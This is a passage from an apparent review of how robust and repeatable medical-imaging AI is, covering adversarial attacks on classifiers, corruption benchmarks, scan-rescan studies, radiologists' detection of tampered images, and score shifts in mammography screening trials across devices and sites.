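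Curl and colleagues conclude that success rates alone do not adequately describe the risk. Reporting the perturbation's size as well is good advice, but the weak correlations do not show that size is unimportant. At budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, white-box attacks on the convolutional networks succeeded 93% to 94% of the time, and transferred attacks 75% to 79%. The attacks may already have reached their maximum effect at the smallest budget. Joel and colleagues' networks lost most of their accuracy at even smaller budgets.

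A more serious problem is that Curl and colleagues counted every image misclassified after the perturbation as a success, including those the model had already misclassified before it. They also had not trained the networks on the medical images. A network that guessed at random among the nine tissue classes would be wrong 89% of the time, so the attack would have an 89% "success rate" even without a perturbation. White-box attacks did better than transferred ones, so the gradients had some effect. But the high success rates against transformers, including 100% on chest X-rays, may largely reflect poor accuracy on unperturbed images. A fairer measure would count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

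### Small benchmark images

Many robustness benchmarks use images only 32 or 64 pixels wide, because attacks and adversarial training take much less computation at that size. A CT slice is usually 512 pixels wide, and a digital chest X-ray is often 2,000 or more. Shrinking an X-ray from 2,048 to 32 pixels wide averages 4,096 original pixels into each new pixel.

Averaging each block of pixels into one can erase the visible sign of disease. A round nodule 20 pixels across covers about 8% of such a block. If the nodule falls within one block and is 0.2 brighter than its surroundings, on a scale from 0 to 1, the new pixel is only 0.015 brighter, or about four grey levels. A perturbation of 4/255 could then remove the nodule completely, so a changed prediction would not be a mistake.

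Shrinking images can make a noise test much harsher than it looks, but it makes attacks weaker. Averaging 4,096 pixels into one reduces independent noise by a factor of 64, so noise of one grey level in the small image corresponds to 64 levels in the original. An attack can change fewer pixels in a small image, so its combined effect is smaller. By the square-root rule described earlier, a network with 512-pixel inputs would be about 16 times as sensitive to an attack with the same ε as one with 32-pixel inputs.

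Robustness tests should use images of the size the clinical network receives, which may be smaller than the scanner's original. Bortsova and colleagues shrank their retinal photographs to 512 pixels and their X-rays to 256. An attacker who alters the original file must also ensure the perturbation still works after the image is shrunk.

A file's bit depth sets how many brightness levels it can store, which affects whether very small perturbations survive when an image is saved. Many scanners store 12 bits per pixel, or 4,096 levels. A change of 0.001 of the full range is about four levels in a 12-bit file, but an 8-bit file would probably lose it to rounding. An attack that works on unrounded numbers in a computer's memory may therefore fail once the image is saved in one file format but still work in another.

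### False stability under weak noise

Some defences add random noise to an image and measure how much the model's response changes. *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) shows why it can be a mistake to trust a response that hardly changes.

They studied CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies a photograph by comparing its features with those of written class names. They measured drift in the image features, not in the final prediction:

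τ(x) = ‖F(x) − F(x + noise)‖₂

where F(x) is the list of features for image x. Under weak noise, attacked photographs drifted slightly less than clean ones, an effect known as false stability. As the noise grew stronger the order reversed, and attacked photographs drifted much more. The same reversal appeared with uniform and Gaussian noise and at attack budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Strong changes in colour or geometry also made attacked images drift more.

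A wrong prediction can be more stable under noise than a correct one. PGD keeps raising the loss after the prediction has flipped, so the attacked image may end up far beyond the decision boundary. For example, if the boundary is flat and a clean image lies 0.05 from it in the L2 norm, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel flips the correct prediction about 16% of the time. The same noise almost never flips the wrong prediction for an attacked image that lies 0.5 beyond the boundary.

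Malik and colleagues explain the reversal by proposing that the attack moves the image's features into a small, isolated region. Weak noise leaves them inside it, while strong noise pushes them out and back towards the features of clean images. The difference between clean and attacked images largely disappeared in adversarially trained models, which supports this explanation. A flat boundary can't explain the reversal, because the clean image's prediction would then flip more often than the attacked image's at every noise level.

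They used drift under strong noise to decide which images needed a defence. Across eight datasets, this raised the average of clean and adversarial accuracy from 65.7% to 71.4% for one existing defence and from 68.4% to 73.2% for another. An attacker who knew about the check could try to keep drift low at that noise level too, much as the medical attack described above evades feature detectors.

Low drift at one noise level therefore shows only that noise of that strength rarely changes the predicted class, which may be wrong. Even without an attacker, a network that recognises pneumothorax by the chest drain used to treat it may miss the condition in an untreated patient at every noise level.

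High drift also doesn't prove that an image was attacked, especially in medicine. Malik and colleagues worked with everyday photographs, and in one test they added uniform noise of up to 48 grey levels in either direction. Noise that strong could hide a faint nodule, so an unaltered scan of early cancer might drift as much as an attacked one.

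## Experiments with ordinary noise and repeated images

Most changes to medical images happen without an attacker, such as when a technician sets a different exposure, a patient breathes, or a slide scanner loses focus. Researchers measure how much these changes move a model's predictions by adding simulated defects to existing images, or by taking two images of the same patient and comparing the model's outputs. *Rethinking Machine Learning Model Evaluation in Pathology* (2022) recommends both methods. Simulation is necessary because it is impossible to collect examples of every defect, and repeated images reveal variation that researchers did not think to simulate.

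### Simulated defects

*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) is the benchmark that Mouton and colleagues later used to test adversarial training. It adds simulated defects to the test images of 12 public datasets covering nine types of imaging. Every dataset gets JPEG compression and pixelation, along with defects that tend to occur in its type of image. X-rays get noise and changes in contrast, and tissue slides get air bubbles and stray deposits of stain. Skin photographs get dark corners from the dermatoscope (a magnifying device for examining skin) and printed characters from the camera. Each defect has five levels of severity.

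Di Salvo and colleagues trained five network designs on the ordinary images at 224 by 224 pixels. The table gives each design's balanced accuracy, averaged over all 12 datasets.

| Network | Unchanged images | Corrupted images | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 |
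| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 |

Four of the networks were within two points of each other in accuracy on unchanged images but almost 13 points apart on corrupted ones. Someone choosing by accuracy on unchanged images would have preferred DenseNet-121 to the vision transformer ViT-B/16, even though ViT-B/16 was far more stable.

These averages don't estimate how accurate a network would be in a hospital, because they give all five severity levels equal weight and the highest levels are extreme. Brightness, for example, can rise by a factor of 1.9, and a technician would probably retake an image that bad.

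Training on simulated defects helps, though much of the benefit is limited to defects the network has already seen. This training raised a ResNet-18's average AUC on corrupted images from 0.84 to 0.93. When Di Salvo and colleagues tested the network only on categories of defect left out of its training, the gain was 0.040. RandAugment, a general-purpose method that randomly alters training images without using medical knowledge, produced a gain of 0.039. A hospital would therefore need to know which defects its images are likely to have. Other benchmarks are based on different assumptions about which defects are likely. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced MediMeta-C, which applies the same seven defects to high-resolution images of every type.

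Zhang and colleagues measured probabilistic robustness, the share of randomly drawn perturbations that leave the prediction correct. They used PathMNIST, a set of 107,180 images of bowel tissue in nine classes. Their ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of unchanged test images correctly. The table compares its probabilistic robustness under several corruptions with that of ResNet-50, which classified unchanged images more accurately.

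| Corruption | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.20% | 40.74% |
| Defocus | 66.03% | 72.32% |
| Increased brightness | 62.84% | 67.91% |
| Reduced brightness | 76.83% | 77.03% |
| Altered saturation | 77.03% | 76.89% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a more accurate model is not necessarily more robust. ResNet-50 gained nothing under altered saturation and almost nothing under motion blur, but did clearly better under defocus. The MedMNIST-C results support this conclusion more strongly, because the ranking of the networks changed by a wide margin.

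An average robustness of 40.20% could mean that the network classifies each image correctly under about 40% of the random blurs, or that it is always right about 40% of the images and always wrong about the rest. In the first case, rescanning a blurred slide might well correct an error, but in the second it would do so only if the new scan was sharper. Reporting the distribution of robustness across images would distinguish the two cases. Zhang and colleagues also don't compare their blur with that of real slide scanners, so the figure does not show how often a laboratory would get a wrong answer.

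### Small changes near the decision threshold

In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2021), Young, Fernandez and colleagues tested networks that distinguish melanoma from ordinary moles. The networks did at least as well as dermatologists on standard measures. One test set came from a veterans' hospital in San Francisco, where staff had photographed skin lesions for remote diagnosis. Young and colleagues set the decision threshold at 20.9%, where the main model matched the sensitivity of dermatologists deciding whether to order a biopsy.

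For 79 of these lesions, the hospital had several photographs taken during a single visit. The model classified at least one photograph as melanoma and at least one as a mole for 24 of the 79 (30%). Some photographs differed in angle or magnification, which made the test harder than if they had all been taken the same way. The test was still realistic, because clinics routinely take such sets and any photograph in them might be given to the model.

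Young and colleagues also altered single photographs by rotating them, flipping them, or changing their brightness or contrast, none of which affects the true diagnosis. Across three test sets, the median change in the melanoma score was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet in the veterans' hospital set, the decision changed for 16 of 101 lesions.

As in the five-patient example earlier, a small drift can reverse a decision when the score is close to the threshold. A median over all lesions mostly reflects those with scores too far from the threshold for a small drift to reverse the decision.

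However, a shift of 0.014 near the threshold would not by itself change 16% of decisions. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, raising all of them by 0.014 would move only 1.4% of lesions across any given threshold. Some changes were much larger than the median. The interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the changes, was 0.035, so at least a quarter of the changes were 0.035 or more. Young and colleagues also counted a lesion as unstable if any of its altered copies crossed the threshold, so each extra copy added another chance of crossing. The probability that a single rotation or change in brightness would reverse a decision must therefore be lower than 16%.

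The model's decisions about the same lesions often changed under several unrelated alterations, as expected if those lesions' scores were close to the threshold. This suggests referring lesions with borderline scores to a dermatologist, but that depends on scores that reflect real uncertainty, and these did not. On the veterans' hospital images, the model's confidence implied an accuracy of 90.7%, but its actual accuracy was 77.2%.

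Training the networks on images with altered rotation, brightness and contrast had not solved the problem. Averaging the predictions for several altered copies of each photograph did not improve the AUC, though it may have made the decisions more consistent.

### Two photographs of the same cervix

Drift can be large. Lemay and colleagues show two photographs of a precancerous cervix, taken on the same day, that one network scored at 0.01 and 0.98. They chose this pair as an illustration, and it is extreme even for that network. The network's 95% limits of agreement were 0.68, so the two scores differed by more than that for about one woman in 20. No reasonable band of "borderline" scores would have caught this case, because both scores were near the ends of the scale.

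They studied four tasks using images of the same patient from the same visit, but only the cervix images were true repeats. The table shows which images they compared and how often two-class models gave inconsistent decisions for the same patient. The last column is for Monte Carlo dropout, their technique of averaging predictions from several runs with random units switched off.

| Task | Images compared | Ordinary model | Monte Carlo dropout |
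|---|---|---|---|
| Knee arthritis | An X-ray and its mirror image | 5% | 2% |
| Cervical precancer | Two photographs | 23% | 13% |
| Breast density | Different standard mammogram views | 22% | 19% |
| Retinopathy of prematurity | Different parts of the retina | 31% | 25% |

The retinal figures are partly due to unfamiliar images, because the network had been trained only on the central view. Mammogram views also show the breast from different directions, so some disagreement between them is understandable. The cervix result is the best guide to ordinary repeatability.

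Across all four tasks and three types of classifier, Monte Carlo dropout reduced disagreement by an average of 7 percentage points and narrowed the limits of agreement by 16. On the cervix images alone, it reduced disagreement by an average of 11 points. The scores still covered about the same range, so the technique was not simply pulling every prediction towards the middle. The technique also made the scores better estimates of the probability of disease. The benefit levelled off after about 20 runs per image, and training with dropout helped somewhat even without the repeated runs.

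One exception was a three-class retinopathy model, for which disagreement stayed at 23%. Results were mixed for regression models, which predict severity as a number instead of choosing a class. Disagreement fell from 31% to 19% for the cervix and from 19% to 14% for the knee, barely changed for breast density, and rose sharply for retinopathy, as described earlier. Accuracy fell on all four tasks. The paper's discussion lists the cervix among the cases where dropout did not make the regression model more repeatable, which contradicts its results table. Lemay and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

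*Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy including HPV genotyping* (Parham, Egemen and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test of repeated photographs, carried out in Lusaka. Nurses photographed each woman's cervix three times with a Samsung smartphone, and a network classified each photograph as normal, indeterminate, or precancer/cancer. The network worked only after some retraining on images from this phone. The results did not affect anyone's treatment.

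The table compares the network's classifications of the first two photographs of 920 women.

| First photograph | Second: normal | Second: indeterminate | Second: precancer or cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 377 | 67 | 15 |
| Indeterminate | 56 | 175 | 33 |
| Precancer or cancer | 8 | 19 | 170 |

The two classifications agreed for 79% of the women. Most disagreements were between neighbouring classes, but 23 women (2.5%) were classified as normal from one photograph and as having suspected precancer or cancer from the other. If a programme screened 100,000 similar women with one photograph each, a second photograph would completely reverse the result for about 2,500 of them.

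The network was least consistent on the middle class, indeterminate. When it classified one photograph as indeterminate, it classified the other the same way only 67% of the time, compared with 84% for normal and 82% for precancer or cancer. Overall agreement therefore depends on the mix of patients. More than half the women in Lusaka had a normal cervix, so the same network would probably agree with itself less often in a clinic that saw mainly borderline cases. Parham and colleagues intend to combine the classification with a test for the type of human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of most cervical cancer. The virus type strongly predicts risk by itself, so the test would limit the harm from an inconsistent classification.

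Chest X-rays, which hospitals take in a more standard way, gave better results. Kim, Park and Goo compared pairs of X-rays taken a short time apart from patients with lung nodules. At a threshold chosen for high specificity, a detection program gave different results for 15 of 169 pairs (8.9%). Results varied less for nodules that were conspicuous or had a large solid part. Kim, Park and Goo call the program robust in general, but all these patients had nodules serious enough for surgeons to remove, and radiologists are most likely to need help with faint ones.

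### Repeat scans and segmentation

In *Deep learning models for deriving optimised measures of fat and muscle mass*, Thomas, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 19 segmentation models on abdominal MRI scans. Doctors are interested in measuring muscle and fat because losing either is a bad sign in people with cancer. The scans came from 49 patients with colorectal cancer, each scanned twice before treatment began. Most of the models are combinations of the same few networks, so they are less varied than 19 separate networks would be.

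The table gives the within-subject coefficient of variation, which is the typical variation between measurements of one patient as a percentage of their average. Of the 19 models, 15 are convolutional.

| Tissue | Convolutional models | Transformer models |
|---|---|---|
| External muscle (the outer muscles of the trunk) | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Fat under the skin | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Fat around the organs | 9.8% | 13.7% |
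| Psoas (a deep muscle beside the spine) | 23.2% | 24.4% |

The choice of tissue mattered far more than the choice of model. The external muscle is large and has clear edges, while the psoas is small and hard to outline. Human experts also disagreed about the psoas, and in a separate comparison people drew the three least accurate outlines of it. Some of the variation may not come from the models, because the scans covered only part of the abdomen and a slightly different position would change how much of the psoas was in view.

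The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), another common statistic, would have hidden the problem. It compares the variation between a patient's own scans with the variation between patients. It was typically above 0.9, which researchers usually call excellent. People differ so much in size that a model can rank them reliably even if its measurements of each person vary a good deal. Such a model is adequate for comparing patients, but not for following one patient over time.

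Thomas and colleagues used the repeat scans to decide when a change was real. For one of the best models, external muscle had to shrink by more than 5.2% or grow by more than 5.5% to exceed the normal variation between scans. After 180 days of treatment, 12 of 38 patients had lost more than that and 5 had gained more, although the group's average had not changed significantly. Doctors often use the psoas to estimate muscle mass, usually from a single CT slice, but by the same calculation a patient's psoas would have to shrink by nearly half before anyone could be confident that it had shrunk.

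In *Confidence Matters*, Wickremasinghe, Gibogwe and colleagues (2026) used MRI scans of 112 healthy volunteers, each scanned twice on the same day. Their network outlined the heart and calculated the ejection fraction, the share of blood a ventricle pumps out with each beat. For the left ventricle, the two results differed by about 3 percentage points on average, which is good agreement by the usual standards.

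The researchers then produced several estimates from each scan to obtain a 95% confidence interval. With Monte Carlo dropout, the intervals were very narrow. In the larger group of volunteers, the average estimate from one scan fell inside the other scan's interval only 7% to 12% of the time, depending on the measurement. When they produced the estimates by slightly rotating, cropping, blurring or brightening the images instead of using dropout, this rose to 27% to 58%.

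Wickremasinghe and colleagues' results are better explained by intervals that were too narrow than by their own conclusion that the model is less precise than the usual statistics suggest. Dropout changes the network but not the image, so it doesn't measure the effect of a patient lying down again in a slightly different position. Even an interval that accounted for all of the variation between scans would contain a second result only about 83% of the time, because the second scan varies too. The finding does not contradict Lemay and colleagues, who used dropout for a different purpose. Averaging the runs can make a prediction more repeatable, even though their spread poorly predicts how much the result will change on the next scan. The spread may still help to identify unreliable parts of an outline. *The impact of uncertainty estimation on radiomic segmentation reproducibility and scan–rescan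 repeatability* reports that taking uncertainty into account when outlining kidneys on MRI made more of the resulting measurements repeatable.

Neural networks can be more repeatable than the methods they replace. In *Effect of head motion-induced artefacts on the reliability*, several deep learning programs outlined the brain more consistently on repeat MRI scans than FreeSurfer, a long-established conventional program. *Repeatability of two semi-automatic artificial intelligence approaches for tumor segmentation in PET* compared a neural network with simpler rules, such as outlining everything above a certain brightness. The network's two measurements differed by more than 10% for 3 of 28 tumours, compared with 12 or 13 for the conventional methods. However, this comparison left out two tumours that the network missed completely.

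### Commercial software

The simplest test is to give a program the same image twice. *Automated interstitial lung abnormalities detection at CT* found that a system for detecting early lung scarring always gives the same scan an identical score, so any change in its score must come from a change in the scan. General-purpose AI models can be less consistent. In *Quantitative estimation of pleural effusion volume on chest radiography*, one such model's estimates of the fluid volume around the lungs had an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.99 within a session but 0.88 between sessions. Two radiologists had ICCs of 0.87 and 0.91.

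S-Detect is Samsung's program for classifying breast lumps on ultrasound. In *Intrasystem Repeatability of S-Detect for Breast Ultrasound Classification With Identical Static Images*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used it to analyse 398 stored images twice, at least four weeks apart. Each time, an operator placed the cursor near the centre of the lump and the program drew the outline. The classification changed for 7 lumps (1.8%), all from benign to malignant. Two were cancers that the program had missed the first time, and five were new false alarms.

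Liang and colleagues attribute the changes to the software and not to the operator, but the cursor position is a more likely cause because it was the only input that could differ. All seven changes went the same way, which would happen only about once in 64 trials if both directions were equally likely. The researchers suggest that this pattern reflects a cautious threshold, but a fixed threshold would make both analyses equally cautious, so it can't explain why the second produced more positive results. The operator may have placed the cursor slightly differently in the second round.

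Real repeat scans are a harder test. Two studies used AI-Rad Companion, software from Siemens Healthineers that measures the aorta, spine and coronary arteries on chest CT. All the participants had a second scan within a few months because the first had shown a lung nodule, and the researchers assumed nothing else had changed. *Repeatability of AI-based, automatic measurement of vertebral and cardiovascular imaging biomarkers* (Hamelink, van Tuinen and colleagues, 2025) tested a prototype on 632 people. *Repeatability of AI-quantified incidental findings on lung cancer screening CT scans* (Bunk, Bruins Slot and colleagues, 2026) tested it on older scans from 1,436 people. Some of the 2026 study's authors work for Siemens.

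Measurements of the aorta and spine typically differed by less than 5% between scans. Measurements of coronary calcium, a sign of heart disease, varied much more, with a median difference of 28.5% in the first study and 29.5% in the second. The heart moves during these scans, which blurs the calcium, and a small deposit can double in measured size without much absolute change. In the 2026 study, 72.6% of people stayed in the same calcium category, out of four, and 82.3% stayed in the same emphysema category.

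Agreement was highest for an enlarged aorta, at 97.6%, but this figure is misleading because few people had one. The study's percentages imply that about 60 people had an aorta wider than the 45 mm threshold on the first scan, and only about 38 of them were still above it on the second. An enlarged aorta is unlikely to shrink in three months. The average difference between the two measurements was 0.8 mm, so most of the people who fell below the threshold were probably close to it already, like the skin lesions for which the model's decision changed after a slight rotation.

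Both studies also removed faulty measurements before calculating repeatability. The 2026 study removed up to 6.6% of pairs, some because of poor images or earlier surgery. The 2025 study, in which a researcher checked every outline, removed a larger share. Of 605 people with calcium measurements, 520 had adequate outlines on both scans. Of those 520, 422 (81%) stayed in the same risk category, but they make up only 70% of everyone measured. The faulty outlines also tended to belong to people with a lot of calcium, whom an error could harm most. The published repeatability therefore applies to the software when a person checks its output.

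### Does resistance to attacks predict repeatability?

White-box attacks often change every decision a classifier makes. In the experiments with repeated images, about 2% to 30% of two-class decisions changed, depending on the task and how much the images differed. These figures come from different models, so they can't show whether the models that resist attacks best are also the most repeatable. No published study appears to have measured both properties in the same medical models.

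Some connection between sensitivity to attacks and sensitivity to noise is plausible, because a network whose output rises steeply in many directions should react more strongly to both. In *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, the network that best withstood attacks on brain segmentation also lost the least accuracy under random noise. Mouton and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on most sets of corrupted images.

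But repeat images differ in ways that added noise and blur do not reproduce. When a patient moves slightly, every edge in the picture moves too, and the pixels along a sharp edge may change by a hundred grey levels or more. Attack experiments usually allow changes of fewer than ten. The pixel values of two photographs of the same cervix therefore differ much more than those of an image and its attacked copy. A network could resist every perturbation of eight grey levels and still give different predictions for those two photographs.

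Evidence from training methods also suggests that robustness to attacks and robustness to natural variation are partly separate. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues point out that adversarial training alone does not guarantee robustness to natural variation. AugMix, which trains a network to give consistent predictions for altered copies of an image, helps with natural variation but does not protect against attacks. Combining the two methods gives some protection against both, but with somewhat lower accuracy under attack than adversarial training alone.

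A direct test would take fairly little effort. Researchers could train a dozen or more networks on the same images, some with adversarial training and some without, and find the smallest adversarial perturbation that changes each patient's result. They could then check whether the networks that need larger perturbations also give the same result more often on repeat images of the same patient. The perturbations would have to start well below one grey level, since nearly all ordinary networks fail at larger sizes and would look equally fragile. The analysis would also have to account for how close each score is to the threshold. A borderline patient's result is easy to change with an attack and likely to differ on a second photograph, so the two measures would be correlated across patients even if a network's resistance to attacks were unrelated to its repeatability.

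## Reader studies and observations of deployed systems

In most hospitals, a radiologist looks at both the image and the model's result, so a wrong prediction does less harm if the radiologist notices that someone has altered the image or that the prediction doesn't fit it.

### Would a radiologist notice?

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues trained a network to detect breast cancer on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. They then used a generative adversarial network, a program that learns to produce realistic images, to remove cancerous tissue from some mammograms and insert it into others. The alterations changed the model's answer for 251 (69.1%) of the 363 mammograms it had classified correctly. The answer changed for 42 of the 44 mammograms with cancer removed and 209 of the 319 with cancer inserted.

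These alterations changed the anatomy in the picture rather than adding small noise, so a model that found no cancer after the program had erased the tumour classified the altered image correctly. A perfectly stable model would also have found no cancer. The 69.1% mostly reflects how convincing the forgeries were and is not comparable with the success rates of attacks such as PGD.

Five breast radiologists then judged whether each of 436 mammograms was real. Half the images were fake, and the readers spotted between 29% and 71% of the fakes. After studying 100 real mammograms side by side with their altered versions, the readers judged 440 new images and spotted between 27% and 70% of the fakes.

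| Reader | Years of experience | Fakes spotted, before and after training | Real images accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 2 | 13 | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 3 | 12 | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 4 | 7 | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| 5 | under 1 | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

The share of fakes spotted can be misleading on its own, because a reader who called every image fake would spot them all. Reader 2 went from spotting 51% of the fakes to 65%, but the share of real images this reader called fake also rose, from 35% to 51%. Reader 2 had become more suspicious without getting any better at telling real images from fake ones. Only Reader 3 clearly improved. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the extra false alarms might be tolerable in a clinic, but a radiologist could hardly work while doubting half of all genuine mammograms.

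The study asked the radiologists to judge whether images were real or fake, not to make a diagnosis. Before training, their accuracy across all the images was between 53% and 82%. The range of 29% to 71% covers only the fake images, although a press release from UPMC (2021), the medical centre where several of the researchers work, describes it as the experts' accuracy in judging whether images were authentic.

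Researchers at Ben Gurion University in Israel asked radiologists to diagnose CT scans in which software had added or removed lung cancers. According to Radiology Today, the radiologists judged 94% of the patients whose cancers had been removed from the scans to be healthy. After the researchers told them about the tampering, they still misdiagnosed 87% of the scans with removed cancers and 60% of those with added ones. The warning helped much more with added cancers, perhaps because an added tumour can look odd while a removed one leaves nothing to inspect.

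Entirely fake images can also pass as real. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, a 2026 news release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which AI-generated X-rays deceived radiologists who knew that some of the images were fake. According to a summary by ThreatCluster, a security news site, only 41% of 17 radiologists noticed the fakes before learning the study's purpose, and once they knew, they classified 75% of the images correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

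None of these studies tested the faint perturbations that FGSM and PGD produce. Zhou and colleagues expect those attacks to be easier to catch in practice. A radiologist may not see the noise but would still see the tumour, and so would notice the model's error. This protection depends on someone reading the image independently, so it fails if the software decides which images a person sees or if the radiologist defers to the score. It is also weak for borderline images, on which experts disagree.

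Radiologists may also be unable to tell when a model is likely to fail. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, gave ten radiologists and several neural networks the same 720 mammogram exams, at nine levels of blur from none to severe. Blurring made both worse at finding microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that appear as white specks. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blurring made the networks worse but had no measurable effect on the radiologists.

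The networks had been using fine detail that the radiologists did not need, and much of it lay outside the areas they found most suspicious. This detail resembles the non-robust features described earlier, although Makino and colleagues removed detail instead of reversing it. Training the networks on blurred images stopped the blur from reducing their ability to separate malignant soft tissue lesions from other cases. If a network has not been trained this way, a radiologist could find a slightly blurred mammogram readable and have no reason to distrust the network's score.

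### A silent trial at 12 screening sites

Reader studies use images that researchers have prepared. A hospital can also test a model on ordinary patients by running it silently, so that the software analyses each image but its results don't affect anyone's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of Google's mammography software at 12 London sites belonging to two screening services of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The trial covered 9,266 women between November 2023 and February 2024.

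The software had done well in a larger test on old mammograms from 115,973 women. Over 39 months of follow-up, it detected 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. These figures look low because they include cancers that appeared only after the screening visit. The software's specificity was 94.3%, slightly lower than the reader's 95.2%.

Kelly and colleagues used older data to set a separate threshold for each service. After about two weeks of the silent trial, they compared the software's recall rate, the share of women it would call back for more tests, with the first reader's. The software would have recalled far too many women, so they raised the thresholds.

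| Service | Period | Software's recall rate | First reader's recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| 1 | New threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | Original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | New threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The target was a recall rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. The first service just met it, partly because its human readers also recalled more women in the second period. At the second service, the rate was still 5.3 points above the first reader's after one adjustment.

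The trial was silent, so the software's results did not affect care and no woman had unnecessary tests because of them. In actual use, the software would replace the second of two human readers, and a panel would settle disagreements, so many of the extra recalls would have gone to the panel first. In a simulation on the older mammograms, the software increased the panel's reading work by 60%, even though the recall rate was only 6.5%. It reduced total reading time by 32%.

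### Why the AUC did not reveal the problem

The software's AUC, calculated separately for each breast, was 0.98 both on the older mammograms and in the silent trial, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have seen no change.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose healthy women's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of women with cancer follow the same curve around a mean of 2.9. The AUC is then 0.98. With a threshold of 1.5, the software recalls 6.7% of healthy women and detects 92% of cancers.

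Suppose a new scanner raises every score by 0.33. The order stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.98, but the software now recalls 12.1% of healthy women and detects 96% of cancers. Raising the threshold by 0.33 restores the original results exactly. If the scanner instead moved scores up and down unpredictably, some cancers would fall below healthy cases in the ranking. The AUC would drop, and no new threshold could fully restore the original results.

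The change at the London sites is a score shift, meaning that the distribution of scores differed between two groups of images. Kelly and colleagues could not measure prediction drift because they had no second image of any woman. Their older mammograms dated mainly from 2016 and the new ones from 2023 and 2024, so the women, the equipment and the readers' habits could all have differed.

Kelly and colleagues think new equipment was one of the causes. In the larger test, the software recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, and 6.3% of those imaged on the older Lorad Selenia. But each scanner imaged different women, so this comparison alone cannot show how much of the difference the scanner caused. The human readers had also become less likely to recall healthy women, which widened the gap between them and the software.

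The AUC is less certain than it looks because the trial included only 73 cancers, all found by normal screening. If the software flagged a cancer that the human readers missed, the analysis counted it as a false alarm.

### Resetting a threshold in practice

Recall rates are useful for monitoring because a hospital knows them immediately, while it may take years to learn which women had cancer. But recall rates vary by chance from week to week. At a service that screens 750 women a week, a true recall rate of 6% would usually produce weekly rates between about 4.3% and 7.7%. A jump to 12% would be obvious within a week, but a rise to 7% could go unnoticed for a month or more. The same service would find only about six cancers a week, too few to show whether sensitivity had changed.

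A threshold set to match a recall rate can also be wrong. If more of the women screened have cancer, the recall rate should go up, and if hospitals raise the threshold to bring it down, the model will miss some of those cancers. In London, the share of women with cancer was higher in the second period than in the first. Hospitals therefore need to check a new threshold against confirmed diagnoses as these become available. Kelly and colleagues expect threshold changes to correct moderate shifts, but say that a large change in how scanners produce images may require retraining the model.

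### One program on three mammography devices

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) examined 22,673 mammograms from six sites in a Swiss screening programme. A commercial program, ProFound AI, scored each one from 0 to 100. Blum and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the program alone had decided whom to recall.

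They chose thresholds with the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The threshold with the highest index was 23 for all the mammograms together, but it differed widely between devices. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Cancers | 74 | 21 | 35 |
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
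| Sensitivity at threshold 23 | 90.5% (81.5–96.1) | 90.5% (69.6–98.8) | 65.7% (47.8–80.9) |
| Women flagged at threshold 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Device's own threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Sensitivity at own threshold | 87.8% (78.2–94.3) | 90.5% (69.6–98.8) | 77.1% (59.9–89.6) |
| Women flagged at own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |

A score of 20 would be high enough for a recall on the Philips device but well below the Siemens device's threshold, so radiologists who read images from both could easily misinterpret it. Blum and colleagues warn that a low score might lead a radiologist to dismiss a suspicious finding.

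Separate thresholds reduced the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, while overall sensitivity hardly changed. On the Philips device, they raised sensitivity from 65.7% to 77.1%, but this meant only four more of the 35 cancers were detected. Blum and colleagues also chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, so the results would probably be somewhat worse for new patients.

They conclude that the program performed poorly on the Philips device even with its own threshold, and that a screening programme might have to stop using it on that device. The evidence for this is weaker than for a score shift. With each device at its own threshold, the confidence intervals for Philips and Siemens overlap widely, and a gap this large could easily arise by chance. The program also flagged a smaller share of women on the Philips device than on the others, and a lower threshold might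 have found more of the cancers by flagging more women. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% for Philips, 86.8% for GE and 87.7% for Siemens.

### Is it the device or the patients?

The low Philips scores are unlikely to be due to healthier women being screened on that device. Radiologists working without the program found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened on it, more than on either of the others. The cancers they found also had much lower scores on the Philips device, with a median of 28, compared with 75 on Siemens and 74 on GE.

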